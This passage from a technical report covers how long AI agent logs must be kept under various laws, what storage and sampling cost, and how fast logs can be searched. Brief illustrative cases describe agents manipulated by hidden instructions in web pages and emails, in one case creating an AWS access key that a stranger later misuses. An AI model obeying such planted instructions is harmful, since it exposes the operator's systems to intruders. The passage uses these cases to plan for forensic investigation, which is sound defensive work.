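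The rule's wording fits better with applying the six years to policies and reports of log reviews than to the logs themselves. It requires a mechanism for recording activity and regular reviews of what is recorded, but it treats recording activity in a system and documenting a compliance step as separate duties. Those who apply the six years to logs argue that a log entry is a written record of an activity, and that the rule requires organisations to record activity. Even under the narrower reading, an organisation may need some log entries for six years, because patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their information over that period. If an agent sent a record to an outside party and its log is the only evidence, the organisation needs to keep that entry, or a list of disclosures drawn from it, for six years.

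A hospital could therefore keep records of disclosures, permission decisions and review reports for six years, and delete routine agent events earlier. The disclosure records would be tiny compared with the whole log. Organisations that keep every log for six years avoid the legal argument but build up a large collection of sensitive data.

#### National log periods

The Chinese and Indian periods are close to the AI Act's six months but apply much more widely. Neither depends on whether an AI system is high-risk, and both cover a company's ordinary servers as well as its agents. The shop's refund agent would need six months of network logs in China, even though the AI Act doesn't require them in the EU.

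India's directions also call for the logs to stay within Indian jurisdiction. CERT-In later explained that a company may store copies abroad if it can produce them within a reasonable time. Data protection rules that India published in November 2025 set a longer period of one year for logs of personal data processing. That requirement is due to start in May 2027, so it makes sense for an operator building a log store now to plan for one year of retention.

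### One hiring agent under several rules

Suppose a software company uses a vendor's agent to rank job applicants in San Francisco and Dublin. The agent checks each application against the job's criteria and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The company's support team in Bengaluru runs some of the servers. The vendor put the agent on the market after 2 December 2027, so the AI Act applies in full. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so the company couldn't avoid it by running the agent from California.

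| Record | Who keeps it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco applications, selection criteria, and the agent's inputs and rankings | Employer | 4 years from the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later |
| Agent logs for Dublin applicants | Employer and vendor, each for the logs it controls | At least 6 months |
| Dublin applications | Employer | As long as the employer can justify, for example until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed |
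| System logs from Bengaluru | Employer | 180 days, or 1 year for personal data processing under the new rules |
| Technical documentation of the agent | Vendor | 10 years after the agent goes on the market |

California has the longest retention period for an individual applicant's data. Its regulations define automated-decision data broadly enough to include the agent's inputs and outputs. That clearly covers the agent's ranking of an applicant, but probably not a log entry showing that a tool call took 640 milliseconds, unless the entry helps to explain the ranking. Federal employment rules generally require one year for applicants elsewhere in the US, so applying California's period nationwide would mean keeping most applicants' data longer than the law requires.

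No rule requires keeping everything for ten years, the longest period in the table, although that would be the simplest policy. The ten-year period applies only to the vendor's documents, which need not contain any applicant's name. Keeping everything for four years isn't required either, because California's four-year rule doesn't apply to the Dublin applicants.

Keeping the Dublin records for four years could also be unlawful. The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, and the GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. As datenschutz notizen argues, the AI Act's minimum helps a company justify the first six months. After that, the company needs another reason. California's regulation doesn't count as a legal obligation here, because the GDPR accepts only obligations under EU or member state law. Possible discrimination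 claims are a better reason, but in Ireland an applicant normally has six months to bring one, with a possible extension to twelve. Keeping the records for a year or slightly more is therefore much easier to defend than keeping them for four.

If the company gets 20,000 applications a year and each produces 99 KB of logs, the average for the GitHub agent sessions described earlier, four years of logs take up about 8 GB. Storing that much costs almost nothing, so the reasons to delete the logs are the applicants' privacy and the law.

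Two minimum periods can still apply to the same record. If someone in San Francisco applies for a job in Dublin, California's four-year minimum and the AI Act's six-month minimum may both apply to the applicant's ranking. Keeping the ranking for four years satisfies both, but the company then has to check whether the GDPR also covers this applicant and allows the longer period. Using the longer minimum is the right starting point for a single record, but not for a whole log.

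Such a policy requires each record to have a class, a place and the date its retention period starts, which may not be the date of the event. California's four years may start with the hiring decision, weeks after the agent ranked the applicant, while the ten years for documents start when the vendor puts the system on the market. The company should also process applicants from the two cities in separate runs. If the agent ranks both groups in one prompt, the transcript mixes data the company must keep for four years with data it may have to delete after one.

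If a file in write-once storage mixes Dublin and San Francisco records and Object Lock protects it for four years, the company can't delete the Dublin records on time. Keeping the two sets of records in separate files with separate locks avoids the problem.

A complaint can change how long particular records must be kept. If a rejected Dublin applicant brings a discrimination claim in the fifth month, the company has to place a legal hold on the relevant records, which suspends their deletion because they may be needed in a legal proceeding. The hold should cover that applicant's logs and the rankings of the other candidates for the same job, since the applicant will want to compare them. Records about other vacancies can stay on their normal schedule, unless the claim is that the agent disadvantages a whole group. In that case, the company may need to keep the logs for every vacancy the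 agent worked on.

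## How far back investigators need to see

A legal hold protects only the records that still exist when someone places it. By then the operator may have lawfully deleted the important ones on schedule, because statutory retention periods do not depend on how long a problem goes unnoticed.

For an investigator, that delay decides everything. Let D be the number of days between an event and its discovery, and T the retention period. The record of the event still exists on the day of discovery only when

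D ≤ T

Suppose an agent leaks a customer list on 1 March and the company finds out 100 days later, on 9 June. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, they now start on 11 March and contain nothing about the leak. Scheduled deletion removes the oldest records first, so a log that is too short loses the earliest records of an incident, which usually explain how it happened.

D has to run from the earliest event investigators need, which may come well before the harm. The web agent in Shah and Kathrotia's example picked up hidden instructions long before it acted on them. Deletion also continues after discovery until somebody stops it. If the company takes R days to work out which logs matter and suspend their deletion, the condition becomes D + R ≤ T. In the example, a 110-day log is long enough only if the company reacts within ten days.

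### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best data on D come from computer intrusions. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present in a system before anyone detects it. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers investigations from 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. A month of logs would be plenty if most cases looked like the median, but the distribution has a long tail. Adding up its bands shows how often a log of a given length would reach back to the start of the intrusion:

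| Retention period | Cases covered, 2025 | Cases covered, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 62% | 31% |
| 90 days | roughly 72–78% | roughly 45–53% |
| 180 days | 88% | 67% |
| 365 days | 94% | 80% |

The 90-day figures are estimates because Mandiant groups all cases from 31 days to six months into one band. The lower estimate applies if the cases are spread evenly across that band, and the higher one applies if there are fewer cases toward the six-month end.

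Extending retention from 90 to 180 days raises the share of cases covered by 10 to 16 percentage points. Extending it to a full year adds fewer than six more. The first extension increases the reference fleet's metadata log from 78 TB to 156 TB, and the second increases it to 315 TB, so each additional case takes much more storage to cover.

The overall figures are a poor guide for an operator whose likely attackers stay hidden for a long time. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false identities, so a 90-day log would miss the start of more than half the cases in each group. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, averaged 393 days, according to the executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The report warns that companies with the usual 90 days of logs can't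 tell how such an intruder got in, and that a company unable to prove what was taken may have to assume the worst and disclose that. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Google's announcement of the findings, advises keeping logs "well beyond" 90 days but gives no number. Google sells log storage and so has an interest in this advice, but the distribution of dwell times supports it.

If anything, these figures understate the delay, because they exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered. Mandiant also dates an intrusion from the first evidence of malicious activity, and that evidence can be gone if logs are kept only briefly. If an intruder arrived 200 days ago and the logs go back 90 days, the intrusion may look 90 days old.

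### Are agents' mistakes found sooner or later?

When a coding agent deletes a production database, people notice within minutes. The expenses agent's reimbursement of a sightseeing tour could go unnoticed for longer, because every step succeeded and nobody had a reason to look.

In 14% of Mandiant's cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, typically through a ransom note, and in another 34% from outsiders such as the police or a security company. Neither will report an agent that misreads an expenses policy, so the business has to rely on complaints and its usual checks. A customer who got too small a refund may complain within days. A monthly reconciliation of accounts could take five or six weeks to catch an error, and an annual audit far longer. If the expenses agent makes its mistake in early January and the auditors find it in March of the following year, D is about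 14 months, and a one-year log no longer contains the run.

An agent that misapplies a rule in January will probably still misapply it in November, so engineers can diagnose the fault from records of recent runs even if the earliest records are gone. But they can't use the recent records alone to list everyone who is owed money since January.

The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's data may be the closest match to agents. They had valid accounts and did ordinary work, so little about their activity looked like a break-in. But they were hiding on purpose, which most faulty agents are not, so 122 days is at best a rough guide. In 2026 some agent activity came to light late, in connection with the Hugging Face intrusion discussed in a later section. There seems to be no published distribution of discovery delays for agents' errors. An operator can build one by recording when each incident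 began and when someone noticed it, as long as the logs go back far enough to show the start.

### M-21-31 and what replaced it

The US government's logging memorandum for federal agencies, M-21-31, was an attempt to set retention by what investigators need. It no longer applies, but companies and vendors used it as a benchmark for years.

Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, issued the memorandum in August 2021 as acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The prompt was the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers reached federal agencies through a software update and stayed undetected for about nine months. The memorandum lists what agencies had to log by category, including identity management, network devices, operating systems, cloud services, databases and applications.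 Each type of log has a criticality level from 0, the most useful for detecting threats, to 3, the least useful. Four tiers then measured an agency's progress:

| Tier | Logs the agency keeps as required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Not all of criticality 0 | – |
| EL1, basic | Criticality 0 | August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | Criticality 0 to 2 | February 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | All | August 2023 |

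The tiers also required measures such as central access to the logs and protection against tampering. Most log types had to be kept for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. Google Cloud logs needed only six months of active storage, and full copies of network traffic only 72 hours. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 18 months start when the 12 end. Splunk, which sells log software, adds the two periods together in its guide *M-26-14*, for a total of 30 months.

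The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline for the top tier of federal logging requirements, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

On 22 May 2026, OMB rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect and replaced it with M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, explains that keeping large volumes of logs without a clear use had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable, from cold storage if necessary, for a year.

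In Mandiant's overall distribution, one year covers 94% of cases, and the longer periods would have reached only some of the remaining 6%, so the cut loses little coverage. But federal agencies are the kind of target where spies stay hidden for a long time, and the average BRICKSTORM case lasts four weeks longer than the new minimum. An agency worried about espionage has good reason to keep at least its login and network records longer than OMB now requires.

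CISA published the details in its Logging Reference Architecture on 20 August 2026. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a blog post from a federal IT contractor, points out that an agency could report itself as "Advanced" under the new maturity model and still break the memorandum's baseline rule. The Advanced level, which agencies must reach within 320 days, requires only three months of searchable logs, while the baseline in the same memorandum requires six. Agencies' logging plans were due on 18 November, and the first maturity level is due on 18 December.

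The architecture also covers AI systems. Barmettler says agencies should log user prompts, system prompts (the standing instructions), model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions, among other things. That includes content as well as metadata. The guidance doesn't bind private companies, though CISA encourages critical infrastructure operators to use it as a benchmark. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* highlights the guidance's warning that a connected log source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrive late or lack key details.

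### What the defaults keep

Most operators never calculate D. They accept their products' default retention periods, which vary widely. The table shows some common defaults as the vendors documented them in late 2025. Vendors change these periods, and many depend on the customer's plan, so an operator should check the current values before relying on them.

| Source | What it records | Default retention |
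|---|---|---|
| GitHub Enterprise Cloud audit log | Git operations such as pushes | 7 days |
| GitHub Enterprise Cloud audit log | Other events, such as permission changes | 180 days |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Prompts and replies | 30 days |
| Claude Code's local files | Full transcripts | 30 days of inactivity |
| Google Cloud | Access to data, mostly off until the customer enables it | 30 days |
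| AWS CloudTrail event history | Management actions, such as creating an access key | 90 days |
| Microsoft Purview Audit, standard tier | Activity in mail, files and accounts | 180 days |
| Google Cloud | Administrators' actions | 400 days |

Administrative metadata has the longest retention periods, and most of the shortest ones apply to content. Content is bulky and sensitive, so vendors have reason to delete it sooner, but the evidence of why an agent acted then tends to disappear first. Transcripts kept for 30 days would reach back to the start of only 62% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data.

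Some logs have no default retention period because they don't exist until someone sets them up. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* explains that Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, each have a separate logging mechanism to configure. If a company runs agents on all three but configures logging for only two, it has no logs from the third (T = 0).

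Jackson's *IT log and Record Retention* uses an illustrative scenario to show how operators typically discover a default retention limit. A health care organisation investigates an attack that began four months earlier and learns that its CloudTrail event history goes back only 90 days. The organisation could have had AWS save a permanent copy to its own storage, but only if someone had set this up before the attack.

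### A reconstruction with one record missing

Suppose an IT support agent reads staff requests by email and can create access keys for the company's AWS account. An attacker sends it an email with hidden instructions. All the logs have default settings, and the finance department notices a strange bill on day 45.

| Day | Event | Record | State on day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10:02 | The agent opens 60 emails | Purview, 180 days | Exists |
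| 0, 10:09 | The agent follows the instructions in one of them | Transcript, 30 days | Deleted on day 30 |
| 0, 10:10 | The agent creates an access key | CloudTrail, 90 days | Exists |
| 41 | A stranger uses the key to start servers | CloudTrail, 90 days | Exists |

Three of the four records survive, so the investigators can show that the agent's account created the key and that a stranger later used it. They can't show why the agent created it. An attacker may have manipulated the agent through one of the 60 emails, an employee may have made a legitimate request and then lost the key, or the agent may have misunderstood a harmless message. Each explanation requires a different fix. If an attacker sent a manipulative email and then deleted it from the mailbox, reading the rest won't tell the investigators which explanation is right.

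In general, if a reconstruction needs records from n sources with retention periods T₁ to Tₙ, and no source can stand in for another, it works only when

D ≤ min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Here the shortest retention period is 30 days, so extending CloudTrail to ten years would not help. Keeping the transcript for 90 days would have been enough. A cheaper measure would also have worked. If the agent's software had written the email's ID into the metadata of the key request, and the company had kept that metadata for 90 days, the investigators could have gone straight to the right message.

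### Microsoft's logs after the 2023 mail intrusion

Purview's 180-day retention period stems from an intrusion. From May 2023, a group that Microsoft links to China used a stolen signing key to read mail at some two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed in mid-June because it paid for a premium tier that logged each access to mail items, and an alert its staff had written flagged the unusual entries. Customers on cheaper plans didn't get those records.

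Microsoft drew heavy criticism for charging extra for more detailed logs. In July 2023 it announced that it would give standard customers these logs at no extra cost and double their default log retention from 90 to 180 days. The longer retention took effect that October. In February 2024, Microsoft began extending the more detailed logs to all federal agencies using Purview Audit, whatever their licence.

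Of the two changes, the wider logs would have mattered more for catching this intrusion. The State Department noticed it after about a month, well within 90 days, but might not have noticed it at all without the right type of record.

Retention also limited what Microsoft could learn about how the attackers got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said it suspected the key had leaked through a file from a system crash in April 2021, but because of its log retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. In March 2024, it added that it had not found a crash file containing the key. If the theft did happen in 2021, D was around two years, and neither the old default retention period nor the new one would have preserved the evidence.

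The 180-day default also falls short of the federal rule now in force, which requires agencies to be able to retrieve their logs for a year. An agency on the standard tier therefore has to export its records before they expire.

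## What storage costs and what can be left out

OMB cut federal retention periods partly because agencies found the old ones too expensive. With hosted log services, though, most of the cost arises on the day a record arrives, and keeping it for a year adds fairly little. Once a store has reached its full size, so that daily deletions match daily arrivals, the yearly bill is:

yearly cost = sum over all tiers of (GB stored × 12 months × price per GB-month) + GB written × (ingest price + indexing price) + GB read × (retrieval or query price)

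A tier is a class of storage with its own price and speed. The table gives AWS's list prices for its US East region in autumn 2026. CloudWatch is a hosted log service with built-in search, and the S3 classes hold plain files. Hosted services often include indexing in the ingest price.

| Tier | Storage per GB-month | Charge to read 1 GB | Wait for a file | Minimum billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch Logs | $0.03, plus $0.50 per GB to ingest | $0.005 per GB searched | None | None |
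| S3 Standard | $0.023, less above 50 TB | None | Milliseconds | None |
| S3 Standard-Infrequent Access | $0.0125 | $0.01 | Milliseconds | 30 days |
| S3 Glacier Instant Retrieval | $0.004 | $0.03 | Milliseconds | 90 days |
| S3 Glacier Flexible Retrieval | $0.0036 | Free to $0.03 | Minutes to 12 hours | 90 days |
| S3 Glacier Deep Archive | $0.00099 | $0.0025 to $0.02 | Up to 48 hours | 180 days |

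### Three designs for a year of logs

Suppose the reference fleet logs its 864 GB of metadata a day plus 1.38 TB of new text, storing each piece of text once. That comes to 820 TB a year. The operator keeps all of it for a year, with CloudWatch as the hot tier and Glacier Instant Retrieval as the cold one. Suppose also that logs compress five to one in both tiers, as in a worked example in AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch*, where 30 GB of logs compress to 6 GB.

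In the 90-day design, the collector sends every record to both CloudWatch and S3. CloudWatch deletes its copy after 90 days, and S3 keeps the other for the full year.

| | All hot | 90 days hot, full year cold | Metadata hot, content cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | $410,000 | $410,000 | $157,700 |
| Hot storage | $59,000 | $14,600 | $22,700 |
| Cold storage | – | $7,900 | $4,800 |
| Total per year | $469,000 | $432,000 | $185,000 |

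Ingest makes up at least 85% of the bill in all three designs. The 90-day design, the usual advice for saving money, saves only 8% because every record still goes through CloudWatch ingest before it moves. Sending content straight to cold storage saves about 60%.

The totals are sensitive to a few assumptions. In another AWS example, 72 TB of logs compress to only 30 TB, and at that ratio hot storage in the first design would cost $123,000. The same example uses prices that fall with volume for logs produced by AWS's own services, so ingest averages about $0.18 per GB. AWS also halves the ingest price for its Infrequent Access log class, which has fewer features. The lower price would bring the third design down to about $106,000.

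Searches cost extra. SigNoz's *CloudWatch Pricing Without the Confusion* lists a price of $0.005 per GB, so one query over a full year of metadata costs about $1,600. An investigation with a hundred such queries would cost as much as ingesting the metadata.

Microsoft's security log service, Sentinel, has a wider price gap between tiers. Redress Compliance lists its analytics tier at $4.30 per GB in September 2026, before volume discounts of up to 52%. Ingesting the fleet's metadata alone would cost $1.36 million a year at full price. Microsoft priced ingestion into its cheaper data lake at $0.05 per GB, plus $0.10 for processing. According to Charbel Nemnom's *Master Log Tiering With Microsoft Sentinel data lake*, the processing charge always applies.

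*Understand New Sentinel Pricing Model with Sentinel Data Lake Tier* (Aaida_Aboobakkar, 2025) estimates that keeping 10 GB a day for two years costs $1,520.40 a month through the analytics tier and $202.20 a month if the data goes directly into the data lake. The lower figure matches $15 for ingestion plus $187.20 for storage, with nothing for processing. Adding the $30 processing charge brings it to $232.20, and the analytics tier still costs about 6.5 times as much. Storage makes up about 80% of the data lake total, so an operator who uses the data lake saves money by deleting data sooner.

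According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, the cold storage class Glacier Instant Retrieval bills every file as if it held at least 128 KB. If the fleet saved the new text of each step as a separate file, it would create 63 billion files a year, and its cold storage would cost about $388,000 instead of $4,800, not counting upload charges. Collectors should therefore pack many records into each file.

Even with the 90-day minimum charge, storing a transcript in Glacier and deleting it after 30 days costs about half as much as keeping it in S3 Standard for those 30 days. Choosing Flexible over Instant Retrieval would save about $480 a year on the fleet's content, which is too little to justify making investigators wait hours for a restore.

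### Reductions that lose nothing

Most log lines are a fixed phrase from a program with a few values filled in, so a log compressor can store the phrase once and then only the values. *LogFold* (2026) reaches an average compression ratio of 89.5 to 1 on 16 sets of logs, about six times that of gzip, a common general-purpose compressor. *DeLog* (2026) averages 88 to 1, compared with 34.5 to 1 for lzma, the best general-purpose compressor in its tests. Both methods compress a file of many lines together, while *LogLite* (2025) can also compress single lines as they arrive.

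Agent logs probably compress much less well. LogFold does worse on logs with many unstructured strings, and transcripts consist almost entirely of them. Metadata is more regular, but the random IDs and hashes in it don't compress. If a 1,000-byte record contains a random 8-byte span ID and a 32-byte hash, no general log compressor will get it much below 40 bytes, which limits the ratio to about 25 to 1.

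Compressed 25 to 1, a year of the fleet's metadata would cost about $3,500 in S3 Standard, compared with $180,000 in CloudWatch. With S3, the operator would have to build and run its own search, which is mostly what the CloudWatch price pays for. Better compression doesn't lower a CloudWatch customer's ingest bill, because AWS charges for ingest by uncompressed volume.

The largest lossless saving comes from not storing repeated contexts. Ingesting every context in full would cost the fleet $12.6 million a year in CloudWatch, while ingesting only the new text costs $252,000. With content addressing, software stores each piece of text once under its hash and writes the hash into every record that would otherwise contain the text.

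Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that does this for strings above 1 KB, and ran it on the saved data of seven agent frameworks. It made the data 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and all 310 files passed the restoration checks. An ordinary compressed archive was even smaller. For LangGraph, it took about 0.04 MB per task, compared with 0.50 MB for the program's output, but a reader has to unpack the whole archive to see any of it.

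With content addressing, losing one piece can damage many records. If an agent makes 100 calls and the piece added at call 10 disappears, up to 91 contexts are incomplete. Losing standing instructions does the most damage, because thousands of agents may refer to the same piece. The operator needs extra copies of widely shared pieces and has to keep each piece for as long as any record refers to it. If text were deleted after 30 days but metadata were kept for a year, many of the hashes in the metadata would refer to deleted text.

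Some pieces may never have been logged. In tests by Yu and colleagues, six of the frameworks saved enough to rebuild the conversation before every tested call, but only two of those six also saved the standing instructions. For most of the other four, the instructions are in the agent's code or configuration, so the operator has to keep old versions of the code or configuration too.

A hash still has some use when the text it was computed from is no longer in the log. In the earlier example of the stolen AWS key, a hash in the metadata could have replaced the email's ID, because investigators could have hashed all 60 emails and looked for a match.

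### Reductions that lose information

Other ways of saving space permanently remove information. Elastic's *High-volume data sources for AI-driven security analytics* (2025) lists compromises security teams make to control costs, including logging less detail, keeping logs for less time and leaving out sources with little immediate value. Elastic sells log storage, but the list fairly describes common practice.

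AWS recommends choosing retention by purpose, with 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. It lists incident investigation as a use of operational logs, but in Mandiant's 2025 data, logs kept for 30 to 90 days would reach back to the start of only 62% to 78% of intrusions. AWS also warns against logging only errors, because reconstructing a sequence of events requires the successful operations too.

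*Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits each span into a pattern that many spans share and the values that fill it. The system keeps the patterns for all traces but the values only for selected ones. This reduced storage to 2.7% of the original on average, and Alibaba has run the system in production.

For the shop's refunds, Mint would keep the sequence of steps in every run, so an auditor could probably see that some refunds had skipped the approval step. But for most refunds, the amount, the customer and the approver would be lost. Mint also matches traces to patterns with a Bloom filter, a compact index that occasionally reports a match where there is none, so a pattern is weak evidence about any one run.

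*Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drops spans it can infer from a program's source code. If function A always leads to function B, a record of either one is enough. On two test applications, the system made traces 81.2% smaller and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans.

This method doesn't carry over well to agents. The model chooses the next step at run time, so that step can't be inferred from source code. The method would work technically for the ordinary code around the model, but an auditor who asks whether the permission check ran needs a record of it, because the audit is meant to verify that the code always runs the check.

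### Head, tail and retroactive sampling

Sampling is standard practice in large conventional systems because they produce so much data. One e-commerce system at Alibaba generated around 20 petabytes of traces a day in early 2024, according to Huang and colleagues.

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts. The software usually computes the decision from the trace ID, so every component reaches the same answer and the whole trace is either kept or dropped. The decision can also travel with the request as a flag. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tracing system Jaeger kept 0.1% of traces by default, and that some production systems kept only 0.001%. Head sampling has low overhead because the software never generates records for the other traces, but it can't take into account how a run turned out.

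Tail sampling selects traces after they end, so it can keep every trace with an error or a long delay. But the software must first generate and collect every trace, which takes about 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1%. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* warns that a tail sampler can need dozens or even hundreds of machines, and may have to switch to simpler methods when it can't keep up with the incoming data.

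Agents make this harder because their runs are long. Zhang, Xie and colleagues note that tail samplers typically wait only ten seconds for a trace's data, enough time for two steps by an agent in the reference fleet. If runs last an hour, the sampler has to hold about 94 GB of metadata and new text at any moment. That is manageable, but holding full contexts would take nearly 3 TB.

*Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest tail samplers, reduces each trace to a set of event pairs, such as "refund requested, then error logged". This lets it compare traces quickly and include log messages inside a span, which most samplers ignore. It gives each trace five points for a span with an error status, two for a logged error, one for a warning, and extra points if the trace was unusually slow. It then picks high-scoring traces that differ from each other, and raises its quota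 when an alarm goes off.

Gleaner takes 0.74 milliseconds per trace. At a 1% sampling rate, automatic diagnosis tools were 42% to 107% more accurate with Gleaner's sample than with the next-best sampler's, and they also did better than with the complete data. Presumably the thousands of healthy traces made the faulty ones harder to detect. A good sample can therefore be more useful than a complete log for finding the cause of a fault that somebody has already noticed.

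Retroactive sampling keeps all trace data briefly and collects a trace only when something goes wrong. In Hindsight, a system by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, each machine writes all its trace data to local memory and overwrites the oldest. When a program detects a symptom such as an error or a slow response, it fires a trigger. Each request leaves pointers to the machines it has visited, and Hindsight follows these to gather the whole trace, typically within tens of milliseconds. The designers thought a buffer of tens of seconds was enough because they assumed that triggers would fire quickly, if at all.

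An operator of agents could keep a far longer buffer, since each agent in the reference fleet produces only about 225 MB of metadata and new text a day, or less than 7 GB in 30 days. But a buffer that long is in effect a 30-day log, spread over the machines where agents and intruders can most easily alter it.

### Why a good sample is a bad record

Sampling 10% of traces gives a 90% chance of keeping at least one trace of a fault that recurs in 22 runs, but a 10% chance of keeping the trace of a single harmful run. If the cause and the harm are in separate traces, as with the web agent that saved hidden instructions to its memory, the chance of keeping both is 1%.

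Sampling individual events is worse. If a logger keeps each event with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n events survives whole with probability pⁿ. Keeping 90% of events sounds generous, but for a chain of 15 events:

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

Four out of five such chains would have a gap. For 95% of them to be complete, the logger would have to keep 99.7% of events, so sampling would save almost no storage.

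Sampling can also help an intruder. If sampling depends only on the trace ID, an intruder who can choose the ID can pick one that the sampler will discard. An intruder who controls the first component in a chain may be able to clear the flag that makes later components record.

Engineers often reply that the sampler can keep all suspicious traces and discard only routine ones. Let r be the share of harmful runs that software recognises before it discards them, and s the sampling rate for everything else. Then:

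share of harmful runs kept = r + (1 − r) × s

If the software recognises 50% of harmful runs in time and the log keeps 10% of the runs it misses, the log keeps 55% of harmful runs overall. To keep 95%, the software would have to recognise about 94% of them in time.

That may be realistic for harm that shows at once, such as a command that deletes a production database. But Gleaner's formula would give the expenses agent's sightseeing reimbursement a score of zero. Gleaner also favours rare patterns, but this run followed the same steps as any other reimbursement. According to Wu and colleagues, several leading tail samplers keep over 80% of abnormal traces and under 1% of normal ones. A harmful run that looks normal is therefore less likely to be kept than it would be with random sampling at 10%. Intrusions take a median of two weeks to discover, long after any of these systems has kept or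 discarded the trace.

Alibaba combined head and tail sampling, and over 30 days an average of 27% of its analysts' trace queries failed because the sampler had discarded the trace. On 25 March 2024, for example, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, which nobody could have known at the time would be needed. Investigators might fare worse than these analysts, who were engineers maintaining a website.

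MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* notes that a model call may not be reproducible, so an operator can't recover a discarded agent run by repeating it. When full capture is necessary, MLflow suggests using cheaper storage instead of sampling.

The earlier prices support that advice. The reference fleet could put a sample of its traces in hot storage and keep all of them in cold storage. With a tenth in CloudWatch and all of them in Glacier Instant Retrieval, it would pay about $55,000 a year instead of $469,000. No run would be lost to sampling, but most would be slower to search.

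### What never to sample

Some records are too bulky to keep in full even in cold storage, such as those of every file a build opens, and an operator may have other reasons to keep less. The operator then needs a rule that doesn't depend on spotting harm early. One that works is to go by what the agent did, which the software knows as soon as the run ends. The operator should never sample a record if:

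- a law, a contract or a legal hold requires it
- it shows an agent reading restricted data or changing something that outlasts the run, such as a payment, a deletion, a sent message, a permission or an entry in the agent's memory
- it shows a decision to allow, refuse or approve such an action
- it connects such an action to its cause, for example through a delegation or the hash of a document in the prompt

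The only exception is a record whose information another protected system keeps for at least as long.

Under this rule, eight of the eleven events in the kettle refund must be kept. The software could drop the two model calls that produced the requests for the order record and the refund policy, because the tool calls that followed contain the same requests. It could also drop the model call that wrote the reply, because the record of the sent message includes the text. Sampling will therefore do little to reduce storage for a customer service fleet. A fleet that mostly reads public web pages and saves nothing can apply sampling to nearly all of its runs.

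For the runs it samples, the operator should record the sampling rate, the reason for keeping each trace and the number of traces discarded. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that tracing systems typically discard the reason after selecting a trace. Without these details, an investigator whose search finds nothing can't tell whether the agent did nothing or the sampler discarded the evidence.

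## How fast logs can be searched

A query of one company's logs can take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Faster searches require more storage and computing power, so an operator needs a reason for the search speed it targets.

### Where a latency target comes from

The retention rules described earlier require records to be "easily accessible" or "immediately available" without giving a time in seconds. A US stock market rule did set times for the consolidated audit trail, a central database of orders and trades in US shares and options that the exchanges run so that regulators can reconstruct market events. According to SEC (2022), the database's search tool had to return all trades and related events for one customer or firm within one minute for a single day of data, 30 minutes for up to a month and six hours for up to a year. It also had to handle 300 queries at once without slowing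 down.

The tool missed these limits. A one-day search took up to four minutes for shares and six for options, partly because the software first copied the relevant data into a separate store. After a lawsuit by several exchanges, the SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2023) relaxed the limits to between two minutes and 12 hours, depending on the type of search, and required only 90% of completed queries to meet them. In March 2026 the SEC dropped the tool and its limits to save an estimated $2.5 to $3.5 million a year. SEC staff had already built replacements that query the data in the remaining, more technical ways.

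Data growth probably contributed to the failure. The 2016 plan expected the database to reach 29 petabytes, but SEC (2025) gives a projection of more than 820 petabytes for 2025. A limit on search time is of little use unless it specifies the volume of data to be searched.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are a more useful basis for a search speed target. Four EU laws set such deadlines, including NIS2, which covers cybersecurity in important sectors, and DORA, which covers the digital resilience of financial firms.

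| Law | Who reports | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach | Missing details can follow in phases |
| NIS2 | Companies in covered sectors | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
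| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An incomplete first report is allowed |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72 hours to 96, so operators should check which period applies.

The first report rarely needs a full reconstruction. Under DORA, for example, the root cause belongs in the final report. But the firm has to find out quickly how many customers an incident affects, and each answer usually raises another question. If the questions depend on each other, the longest acceptable latency is:

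latency = time available for log work ÷ number of questions in sequence − time to read an answer and write the next question

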